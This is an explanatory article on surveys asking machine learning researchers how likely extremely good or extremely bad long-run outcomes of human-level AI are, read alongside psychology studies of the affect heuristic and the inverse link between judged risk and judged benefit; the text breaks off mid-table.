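# Why AI researchers give real probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes

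## The survey question and why the answers are puzzling

Since 2016, several teams have surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including when machines will manage particular tasks, how fast progress will go, and what it will mean for people. In one question about the very long run, respondents imagine that machines outdo human workers at every task, then divide 100% of probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 64% of the researchers who answered in 2023 gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

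Psychologists have found that people who see a technology as highly beneficial usually judge it to be less risky, and that people who see it as risky usually rate its benefits lower. That finding alone would suggest that AI researchers split into a hopeful group and a fearful group, each giving little or no probability to the opposite extreme.

### The five-outcome question

The question's wording has barely changed since 2016. Respondents are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. They then give a probability to each of five kinds of overall impact it could have on humanity in the long run, with the probabilities adding to 100%. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the categories run from "extremely good" through "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" to "extremely bad". The question gives "rapid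 growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad one.

Only the two extreme outcomes come with examples, flourishing and extinction. Flourishing can grow by degrees, so a respondent could count many different futures as extremely good. Extinction is a single, irreversible event, but it is only an example, and respondents may also have had other disasters in mind. The 2022 and 2023 surveys therefore included separate questions, each asking for one probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

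The surveys define HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI can exist even if employers keep their human staff. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) say they adapted this definition from one in Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The earlier definition sets a lower bar, since a machine need only carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom's paper describes a survey from 2012 and 2013, though they posted it online much later. Their survey already had a five-option question about outcomes, with probabilities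 that add up to 100%, and its worst option was labelled "existential catastrophe".

The question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so even someone who doubts it ever will must divide 100% among the possible outcomes. If she puts 10% on "extremely bad" and thinks HLMI has an even chance of ever arriving, her overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is 5%. The question also has no end date, so "the long run" may mean fifty years to one person and many centuries to another.

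AI Impacts opened the 2022 questionnaire with a notice that many of the questions involve substantial uncertainty, and asked for "current best guesses". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team also tested its questions on people who explained aloud how they understood each one and how they were reaching an answer. Most questions in the surveys went to a random fraction of respondents to keep the questionnaire short, but the five-outcome question went to nearly everyone. In 2023 respondents had to answer it to continue, so 2,704 of the 2,778 participants did.

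### Who ran the surveys, and whom they asked

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, that studies the effects of advanced AI, led the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A different team ran the 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). All four surveys drew their respondents from people who had published in leading venues, mainly the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

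| Survey | Whom the team invited | Answered | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford), AI Impacts and Yale |
| 2019 | 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018; also the 352 respondents of 2016 | 524; also 84 from 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions |
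| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | AI Impacts |
| 2023 | 20,066 authors who published at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | AI Impacts, with researchers at Bonn and Oxford |

The 2019 survey gave new invitees and people recontacted from 2016 different definitions. The recontacted group kept the old one, while new invitees read a definition of "human-level" machine intelligence, also abbreviated HLMI. This sets a lower standard, requiring machines that together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts cautions that such changes make much of the 2019 data hard to compare directly with the other years. The change may have had little effect on the five-outcome question, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall optimism between the two groups and pooled their 373 answers.

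For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts recruited from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in addition to NeurIPS and ICML. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

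The respondents had all recently published technical work on AI. Of those who answered in 2016, 82% worked at universities, and they came from 43 countries. They know the technology well, but its long-run effects on humanity also depend on politics, economics and how people choose to use it. Grace and colleagues themselves point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

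The 2023 answers are also old by the standards of the field. The team collected them between 5 and 24 October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so none of the respondents had seen the AI systems of 2026. The full article appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, which makes the answers look more recent than they are. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but its results were not yet out in October 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People who share that policy view could still divide the 100% in many different ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 2023 figures show what researchers think today.

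### How to read one answer

Suppose a respondent gives the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, probabilities of 10%, 30%, 30%, 20%, and 10%. The two good outcomes total 40% and the two bad ones 30%, so the respondent is a net optimist, someone who gives good outcomes more total probability than bad ones. A net pessimist does the reverse. Yet this net optimist still sees a 10% chance that HLMI, if it comes, will lead to an outcome on the scale of human extinction.

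Summaries of such answers easily lose the ends. Zhang and colleagues turned each answer into a single score by counting "extremely good" as 2, "on balance good" as 1, neutral as 0, and the two bad outcomes as −1 and −2, each weighted by its probability. For the respondent above the sum is

(0.10 × 2) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.30 × 0) − (0.20 × 1) − (0.10 × 2) = 0.1,

which is a shade better than neutral. Now take a second invented respondent, who answers 0, 30, 50, 20, 0. The score is 0.30 − 0.20, again 0.1. Both are mild net optimists with identical scores, but the first thinks extinction a live possibility and the second has ruled it out. The 64% figure picks up exactly this difference, because only the first respondent belongs to it.

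The first respondent has made a single forecast, which spreads probability over five outcomes, only one of which will happen. Saying that the respondent "expects both" extremes can mislead, because it sounds like two predictions that cannot both come true. A surgeon can likewise tell a patient, without contradicting herself, that an operation has a 20% chance of a complete cure and a 5% chance of killing him. Joint expectation here means giving some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, which a person can do while thinking that neither is likely.

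Respondents also count as expecting both extremes if they give each one any probability above zero, so someone who puts 1% on each counts the same as someone who puts 40% on each. The 64% is the share of respondents who did this, not the probability of any outcome. The remaining 36% may be more striking, because those respondents gave exactly zero to at least one extreme. Read literally, a zero means that the outcome cannot happen, which is a strong belief about the distant consequences of machines that did not exist when the researchers answered. Some of those who typed 0 probably meant a chance too small to bother with.

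The figure shows that individual researchers give probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Averages over the whole group could not have shown this. If half of all researchers were certain of an extremely good outcome and the other half were certain of an extremely bad one, the average answer would put 50% on each, even though no researcher thought both were possible.

### Perceived risk, perceived benefit and feeling

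Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, and perceived benefit is how much good the person thinks it does. Both are opinions and can differ from what accident records or economic data would support. People tend to judge more beneficial things less risky, and vice versa. To explain this inverse link, which *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* has since replicated, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines "affect" as a felt quality of goodness or badness that attaches to a thing, often quickly and sometimes without the person noticing. The habit is called a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because consulting a feeling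 takes less effort than weighing reasons for and against, especially when the judgment is complex, according to *Affect Risk and Decision Making*.

The long-run effect of HLMI on humanity is among the most complex judgments people can make. If the affect heuristic shapes opinions about technology in general, we would expect it to shape opinions about HLMI too. The 64% can still be explained in at least three ways.

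The researchers may have reasoned carefully. Machines that beat people at every task could do the work of scientists and generals as well as clerks. A researcher who takes this definition seriously may conclude that HLMI would make both much better and much worse outcomes possible, much as a stronger drug can cure more and also poison more, and that nobody yet knows which to expect. If so, a sensible forecaster should put some probability on each extreme, regardless of how he feels about AI.

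The form of the question may also produce much of the pattern. Respondents must divide 100% among five categories, one of which mentions extinction. People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories a question lists, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. At full strength, this effect would put 20% on every outcome, including extinction. Even a weak version could lead a researcher with no settled view to enter 5% for "extremely bad" just because the category was listed.

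Feelings may still influence the answers in a way that the headline figure doesn't show. One researcher might like the prospect of HLMI and answer 40, 40, 13, 5, 2, while another dreads it and answers 2, 5, 13, 40, 40. Both would count toward the 64%, since each gave some probability to both extremes. But the one who gave more to good outcomes gave less to bad ones, as the affect heuristic would predict. Whether real researchers resemble this pair depends on how much probability they put at each end, and on whether those who put more at one end put less at the other.

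## How feelings link judged risk to judged benefit

Finucane and colleagues propose that people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling. If so, the implications for AI researchers depend on which people's judgments we compare, and the experiments support some comparisons much better than others.

### From one feeling to two judgments

On this account, experience attaches good and bad feelings to a person's mental images of a thing. The words "nuclear power" might bring to mind a cooling tower, the accident at Chernobyl and a cheap electricity bill, each with its own feeling. Together these feelings form an overall impression, which the person uses to judge both benefits and risks. If the impression is favourable, they rate the benefit high and the risk low.

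Risk and benefit probably rise together in the real world. Finucane and colleagues argue that a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but that society tends to ban activities that are dangerous and nearly useless. Among the activities that remain, the more useful ones should therefore be somewhat riskier on average. Yet people tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as the reverse.

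Suppose that, going by the evidence alone, someone would rate a new medicine 7 out of 10 for benefit and 5 for risk, and a food colouring 3 for both. On those ratings, the medicine is more useful but also more dangerous. But she likes the medicine, so she rates its benefit two points higher and its risk two points lower. She dislikes the colouring, so she does the opposite. She ends up giving the medicine 9 for benefit and 3 for risk, and the colouring 1 for benefit and 5 for risk, so the medicine now seems safer than the colouring as well as more useful.

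The same thing in symbols: let *b* and *r* be the ratings that the evidence alone would support, *F* the person's feeling, and *k* the weight she gives it. Her judged benefit is *b* + *kF* and her judged risk is *r* − *kF*. If feelings have nothing to do with the evidence, the covariance of the two judgments, which is positive when they rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls, is

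Cov(*b*, *r*) − *k*² Var(*F*).

The total can be negative even when the first term is positive, if feelings vary enough or are weighted heavily enough. The total is lower still if evidence of benefit also improves the feeling and evidence of risk worsens it.

One person can feel differently about different technologies, different people can feel differently about the same technology, and one person's feeling about a technology can change when she learns something new. Each kind of variation would produce its own inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit. Evidence for one of these links is not evidence for the others, though discussions of the affect heuristic often don't distinguish them. The distinction matters here because in the AI surveys, many researchers answer questions about a single technology, once.

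### One person, many technologies

Researchers had noticed the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit by 1978, in people's ratings of long lists of hazards. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic connected it to feelings in a study of American participants. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. Alhakami and Slovic recorded these feelings without trying to change them, so their results could not show that the feelings came first.

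Finucane and colleagues followed this up with an experiment on 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia. Each student rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to chemical plants, for their risk to Australian society and separately for their benefit, on seven-point scales. An on-screen clock gave 28 of the students 5.2 seconds per rating, while the other 26 had no time limit. Since weighing evidence takes time, the researchers expected the hurried students to rely more on feeling and to show a stronger inverse link between risk and benefit.

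| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, across all 23 items | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| Average ratings, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Each student's own ratings, across those 21 items (mean) | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Different students' ratings of one item (mean of 23 items) | −0.12 | −0.37 |

A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse link, and 0 would mean no such link. The correlations in the first two rows are strong partly because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual students. A typical student's own ratings followed the pattern much more loosely, although 49 of the 54 students had a negative correlation. These individual correlations were a little stronger under time pressure, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant, even in a test that looked for a change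 in one direction.

Average ratings of risk and benefit are linked even when different people give them, so a rater's wish to be consistent cannot explain the link. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35 to rate 64 activities, including skydiving, buying stocks and drinking tea. Some participants rated both risk and benefit, and others rated only one. The average ratings correlated at −0.85 among people who rated both, and at −0.86 when the risk and benefit ratings came from separate groups. Here too, the correlation within individuals was weaker, with a mean of −0.50.

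Some of this link can be explained without feelings. In a second study by Skagerlund and colleagues, 41 university students rated taking ecstasy 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit on a seven-point scale, and rated reading 1.42 and 6.10. Shoplifting and smoking scored close to ecstasy, and drinking water close to reading. Someone judging only by the evidence would probably give similar ratings, and a list with many such items will produce a negative correlation whether or not feelings play a part. In the larger study, the correlation was −0.92 for health activities but only −0.35 for recreation, where many activities, such as chess and watching television, have little obvious risk or benefit. The inverse link across technologies is thus very well established, but it is much less certain that the affect heuristic explains it.

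### Many people, one technology

Comparing different people's ratings of the same item avoids this problem. Everyone who rates alcohol is rating the same thing, so if those who think it more beneficial also think it safer, the facts about alcohol cannot explain the pattern. The explanation must be something that differs between the people, and their feelings are an obvious candidate.

Among the Australian students with no time limit, the mean correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was only −0.12, and just two of the 23 items, cars and cellular phones, had a significantly negative correlation. Under time pressure, the mean was −0.37, and 13 items had significant correlations. The correlation for alcohol went from 0.07 to −0.71, while the one for nuclear power went only from −0.07 to −0.30. With samples of 26 or 28 people, a single correlation can easily be off by 0.3 or more. But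 19 of the 23 correlations were more negative under time pressure, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Several of the correlations that Finucane and colleagues found among participants without time pressure were weaker than those Alhakami and Slovic had found. They suggest that the earlier participants may have been under some unintended time pressure, since they worked quickly through the ratings as part of a longer experiment. National differences could also have played a part. If time pressure is the explanation, the strength of the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit across people depends a good deal on how much thought a questionnaire allows, and there may be almost no link among people with time to think.

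### One person, new information

To test whether changing people's judgment of risk can change their judgment of benefit, and vice versa, Finucane and colleagues had 219 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a short text about each and rate them again. One group read only that the risks were high, a second only that the risks were low, a third only that the benefits were high, and a fourth only that the benefits were low. For example, the text about the low risk of nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but did not mention its benefits.

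Readers who judge risk and benefit separately should change only their rating of the one the text discusses. After participants read that nuclear power's risk was low, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, as expected, but their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all twelve texts, four for each of three technologies, the changes in average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.75.

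Many individual responses did not fit the pattern in the averages. Of 657 attempts to shift a rating (three per student), only half moved the rating that the text was about in the intended direction. When that rating did move as intended, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Fewer than a quarter of all attempts therefore moved both ratings as predicted.

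Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people, half American and half British. The correlation across the twelve pairs of changes was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British sample. In line with the theory, news of high risk lowered judged benefit by about 1.0 point on the ten-point scale, news of low risk raised it by 0.7, and news of high benefit lowered judged risk by 0.6.

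News of low benefit lowered people's ratings of benefit, so they had taken it in, but it did not raise their ratings of risk as it should have. Those ratings barely changed, falling by 0.14 points. The original data seem to show the same gap, which Finucane and colleagues had already noted for nuclear power and food preservatives. Perhaps news that a technology has little benefit does not worsen people's feelings about it the way news of danger does.

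This gives the causal claim better support than the other two. In a large sample, using a preregistered method, new information about risk changed people's judgments of benefit, and news of high benefit changed their judgments of risk. The changes were modest, though, and the study tested only three familiar technologies, which people rated within minutes of reading a paragraph.

### Whether people could be reasoning instead

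None of these experiments measured how people felt about nuclear power or gas before and after they read, so reasoning could still explain some or all of the link. Finucane and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who rate risk report the net risk, which is what remains after they allow for the benefits. That calculation would make their risk and benefit ratings move in opposite directions. Alternatively, many people may take "risky" to mean simply "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales measure nearly the same thing.

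People might also infer a technology's risk from its benefit, or its benefit from its risk. Someone who learns that a technology is very valuable could infer that engineers and regulators have worked hard to make it safe. But low benefit could also suggest low risk. If society drops technologies that are both useless and dangerous, then a fairly useless one that is still in use is probably not very dangerous. Someone who reasons this way should not raise her estimate of risk on learning that the benefits are low, and the people in the replication did not raise theirs. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* mentions this as one possible interpretation of the result. It would mean that people have some sense of how risk and benefit go together in the world, and use it alongside their feelings.

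The evidence that feelings produce the inverse link comes partly from the time limit. Finucane and colleagues argue that reasoning takes effort, so people in a hurry should do less of it, and the link should weaken if reasoning produces it. Instead, the link grew stronger, at least in comparisons between people. Other researchers have tried to influence feelings more directly. Keller and colleagues found that photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's judgments of risk, and Västfjäll and colleagues found that a bad mood unrelated to the hazards strengthened the inverse link. The replication fits poorly with this second result because it found a stronger link among people in a better mood, although few of its participants were in a bad one.

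Skagerlund and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing people of different ability. They gave 41 students a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people catch themselves before giving a tempting but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. Students who scored higher tended to show a weaker inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit across activities. The correlation was 0.44, or 0.32 after controlling for general intelligence. The second figure was barely statistically significant, the study tried many measures on few people, and the researchers urge caution.

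Later work by Efendić is evidence that feeling does not fully explain the link between judged risk and judged benefit. He found more evidence that judgments of risk depend on what people can recall than on affect. A person who has just read about reactor accidents may think of more things that can go wrong, and fewer good uses, without relying on feeling. Feeling seems to contribute to the link, but nobody has shown how much.

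### Whether expertise removes the link

People who know a subject well might not need to use feeling as a shortcut. Toxicologists are a good test because they are trained to see that a chemical's danger depends on the dose. In *Evaluating chemical risks* (1996), 312 members of the British Toxicology Society judged most risks to be quite low, except for smoking and asbestos, and tended to favour the use of chemicals. Women in the sample perceived higher risks than men and had stronger attitudes against chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian survey, found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their gender, affiliation (such as their employer) and general view of the world. So people with similar training disagree along lines that have little to do with chemistry. Feelings could play a part in this disagreement, but an attitude to chemicals is not the same as a rating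 of their benefits.

*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of British toxicologists that came closer to a direct test. The toxicologists, too, tended to judge riskier items as less beneficial. They also quickly rated each of 30 items, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good, and then judged the risk from a very small exposure, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At that dose, the risk should be close to zero for every chemical. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the risk as higher for chemicals they had rated as worse, with a median correlation of −0.50. A toxicologist may rate a chemical as bad because she knows it is potent, so the ratings don't reflect feeling alone. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that expertise stops people from judging risk by feeling.

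The evidence so far concerns experts who compare one chemical with another. *Expert stakeholders' perception of nanotechnology* (Larsson, Jansson and Boholm, 2019) has the best figures on experts who disagree about a single technology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales from a few atoms to about a hundred nanometres. Its long-term health effects were uncertain, and still are, so it is a closer parallel to AI than aspirin is. In the survey, 167 Swedish specialists from government, industry and other organisations, more than half of them with doctorates, rated the risks and benefits of eleven uses of nanotechnology.

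Specialists who saw more benefit saw significantly less risk for only one of the eleven uses, cosmetics and hygiene products, where the correlation was −0.38. The correlation was −0.21 for food, −0.18 for electronics, and −0.02 for medicine. The eleven correlations average about −0.10, very close to the −0.12 for the Australian students who had no time limit, so on this evidence the specialists look much like ordinary people with time to think.

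The same data also show how misleading it is to mix up the comparisons. The correlation between the specialists' average risk and benefit ratings for the eleven uses is about −0.78, as strong an inverse link as any in the studies of the public. Most of it comes from cosmetics and food, which got the highest ratings for risk and the lowest for benefit. Without them, the correlation shrinks to about −0.24. For most uses, a specialist's view of the benefits barely predicts his view of the risks, but a reader who saw only the −0.78 might conclude that hopeful and worried specialists stand far apart on each use.

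In overall ratings of nanotechnology, Larsson and colleagues did find that specialists who saw more benefit saw slightly less risk. The standardised coefficient was −0.18, about half the size of the coefficient for ethical concern. Government specialists rated the overall risks higher than industry specialists did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on benefits. If one overall feeling drove both ratings, the group that saw more risk should also have seen less benefit.

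Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (Siegrist, Keller and colleagues, 2007) compared 375 members of the public with 46 experts. Perceived benefit helped to predict perceived risk among the public, while the important predictor among the experts was confidence in government agencies. The review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, apparently describing the same study, goes further and says that only social trust played a part in the scientists' judgments. But with 46 people a correlation has to be about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so Siegrist and colleagues could easily have missed a link of the size that the Swedish survey suggests.

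Biotechnology experts did seem to take benefits into account when judging risk. Savadori and Rumiati (2004), in *Expert and public perception of risk from biotechnology*, found that potential harm and potential benefit were the only predictors of the experts' risk estimates for food applications. For medical applications, potential benefit, the experts' knowledge of science, and the number and type of people exposed predicted the experts' estimates, whereas only potential harm predicted the public's.

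### Catastrophe, and what to expect of AI researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, applied the affect heuristic to global disasters in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He described the experiments by Finucane and colleagues and a study of financial analysts by Yoav Ganzach. The analysts expected unfamiliar stocks that they judged to be good to have high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts, since investors want to be paid for taking risks. Yudkowsky argued that people know so little about future technologies that they are nearly always in the position of an analyst judging an unfamiliar stock.

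He gave himself as an example. At first he expected the most benefit from AI, then from nanotechnology, then from biotechnology. He worried about them in the reverse order, and AI did not worry him at all. After he studied the subject in more detail, his ranking of the benefits stayed much the same, but his ranking of the dangers reversed, so that the most powerful technologies now seemed the most dangerous. This is one man's recollection, and it concerns his view of several technologies rather than a disagreement between people about one. But it shows how someone can come to expect both great benefit and great danger from AI. If his feelings explain the early ranking of dangers and the power of the technologies explains the later one, he changed his mind by thinking harder about what the technologies could do.

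The experiments cannot settle whether he was right about catastrophes in general, because participants rated how risky gas or food preservatives were on a scale rather than estimating the probability that a technology would end humanity. People may treat these as different sorts of questions, so what the affect heuristic predicts for AI researchers in each of the three comparisons should be read with caution.

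A researcher who rated HLMI alongside gene editing, nuclear power and other technologies would probably see less risk in the ones he thinks more beneficial. The strongest correlations between judged risk and judged benefit come from this kind of comparison. The five-outcome question doesn't test this, because it covers only HLMI.

New information should also change both of a researcher's estimates. If he reads only about diseases that HLMI might cure, his probability of an extremely bad outcome should fall, and if he reads only about ways of losing control of it, his probability of an extremely good outcome should fall. Going by the replication, however, an argument that HLMI will bring few benefits should barely change his probability of an extremely bad outcome. To test this, someone would have to question the same researchers before and after they read.

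The surveys can test this link by comparing researchers with one another. Those who give a higher probability to the extremely good outcome should give a lower one to the extremely bad outcome, and by more than they would just because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The link should not be strong, though. The correlation between judged risk and judged benefit averaged about −0.1 for both the unhurried students and the Swedish specialists, and −0.37 for the hurried students. AI researchers who have a quarter of an hour for a whole questionnaire might fall between the two.

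If the surveys do show such a link, feeling will not be the only possible explanation. A researcher who thinks HLMI will be easy to control has good reason to consider the best outcomes more likely and the worst less likely, regardless of how they feel about AI.

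## How many researchers expect both extremes, and whether the two go together

Testing the inverse link on AI researchers requires each researcher's probability for the extremely good outcome and for the extremely bad one. The 2023 survey collected both from 2,704 people. But most of the published results either describe each outcome separately or count the people who gave both a nonzero probability. Neither kind of result shows whether researchers who give one outcome a higher probability tend to give the other a lower one.

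### The 2023 answers

The table gives AI Impacts' results for 2023 and the 2022 averages from its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 14% |

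The medians for 2023 add up to 75%, because the person in the middle of the ranking for one outcome is usually not in the middle for the others. For both extreme outcomes, the mean is roughly twice the median, since a minority of respondents gave them high probabilities, which pulled the average up. The median of 5% for "extremely bad" means that the researcher in the middle gives catastrophe a 5% chance. AI Impacts warns against misreading it as 5% of researchers expecting a catastrophe.

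On average, respondents put 68% of their probability on the three middle outcomes and 32% on the two extremes. A few unusual answers can skew an average, but the other figures also suggest that many respondents put most of their probability on the middle outcomes. At least half gave 10% or less to "extremely good", and only about one in ten gave 25% or more to "extremely bad", so at least four in ten must have given the two extremes less than 35% combined.

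Many of the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes therefore think HLMI will probably turn out somewhat good, somewhat bad or neither. But the probability they give each extreme is often too large to dismiss. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

Many respondents who lean one way still give at least a 5% chance to the opposite extreme. Net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, made up 68% of respondents, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of human extinction. That is about a third of all respondents, or nearly 900 people. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

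A question about overall optimism would have missed these people. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 survey in which the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end". 72% chose "extremely" or "somewhat" optimistic, close to the 68% who were net optimists in the larger survey, but their answers don't show how many of them also saw some chance of catastrophe.

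The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia, and whether respondents took their first degrees in Asia, North America or elsewhere. The median for "extremely good" varied more. It was 12.75% in industry against 10% in academia, and 15% for Asia against 10% for the other regions. So the more hopeful groups were not noticeably less worried about the worst outcome. This is weak evidence against an inverse link, because 5% is a popular round number and a median can stay there while the answers around it shift. Seniority made little difference either. Of respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome, though the share was lower, at 48%, among those with twenty years or more in their field.

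Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so the respondents could differ from the rest. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had answered as among those who had not. Since industry researchers gave slightly more probability to the two good outcomes, a fuller sample might be slightly more optimistic. Most respondents do not seem to have taken part to advance a cause, as only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

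### How the answers have changed

| Survey | Median, extremely good | Median, extremely bad | Mean, extremely good | Mean, extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | – | – | 24% | 18% |
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 23% | 9% |

The high average for catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's poll is due in large part to the choice of respondents. Many of the 170 had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on human-level AI, so they had a special interest in the question. Another 29 came from a list of the most-cited authors in the field. Those 29 gave average probabilities of 20%, 40%, 19%, 13% and 8%, from extremely good to extremely bad, which are much closer to the 2023 averages. The comparison is rough because the poll also used a less demanding definition of machine intelligence.

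Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability for "extremely good" fell by half, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Most researchers were about as worried as before, but AI Impacts reports that the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 50% or more tripled, from 3% to 9%.

The 2019 survey does not fit neatly between the two, with a median of only 2% for "extremely bad" and medians of 27%, 16% and 10% for the three middle outcomes. Most of its respondents had read a different definition of HLMI. People also tend to answer in round numbers, which makes medians jump, so the difference between 2% and 5% may reflect a small change in how people answered.

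From 2022 to 2023, the average probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. Chance is a poor explanation for the second drop, which is more than four times the standard error with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The wider choice of venues in 2023 is also a poor explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only two venues in 2022, held very similar views to the whole sample.

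People who left the survey early could explain part of the change. In 2022 only about three quarters of participants answered the five-outcome question, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who stayed in 2022 were more concerned about AI than those who left, the 2022 figures would be too high. Answers to the separate extinction questions barely changed between the two years, which is another reason to doubt that researchers became much less worried.

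The 2016 survey lost respondents in the same way. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, estimated that nearly four researchers did not answer the question for every one who did, and that a quarter of those who agreed to take the survey never reached the question. She added that the invitations were too vague for people to have skipped the survey because of their views on extinction.

After 2022, the average for "extremely bad" fell, but the average for "extremely good" also fell, from 24% to 23%, and the middle outcomes gained. Researchers as a group therefore did not become more hopeful as they became less fearful. But group averages cannot show whether the more hopeful individuals in either year were the less fearful ones.

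Newer answers would help, but the blog of AI Impacts still listed no results from the 2024 survey in January 2026.

### Why 64% does not show that the two go together

Suppose that 80% of respondents gave some probability to the extremely good outcome, 80% gave some to the extremely bad one, and the two answers were unrelated. Then 64% (80% of 80%) would give some probability to both. This matches the survey's figure, which could therefore arise without any tendency for hope and fear to go together.

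The 80% figures are only an illustration. Neither the article by Grace and colleagues nor the AI Impacts results page gives the share of respondents who gave some probability to both extremes. A later reanalysis of the same survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), covers only when researchers expect AI to reach various milestones, not whether they expect its impact to be good or bad.

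Other shares would fit the 64% equally well but would mean something quite different. In each row of this table, 64% of respondents give some probability to both extremes, but the other numbers are invented.

| Give something to "extremely good" | Give something to "extremely bad" | Give nothing to either | Would give to both if the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
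| 80% | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% | 49% |

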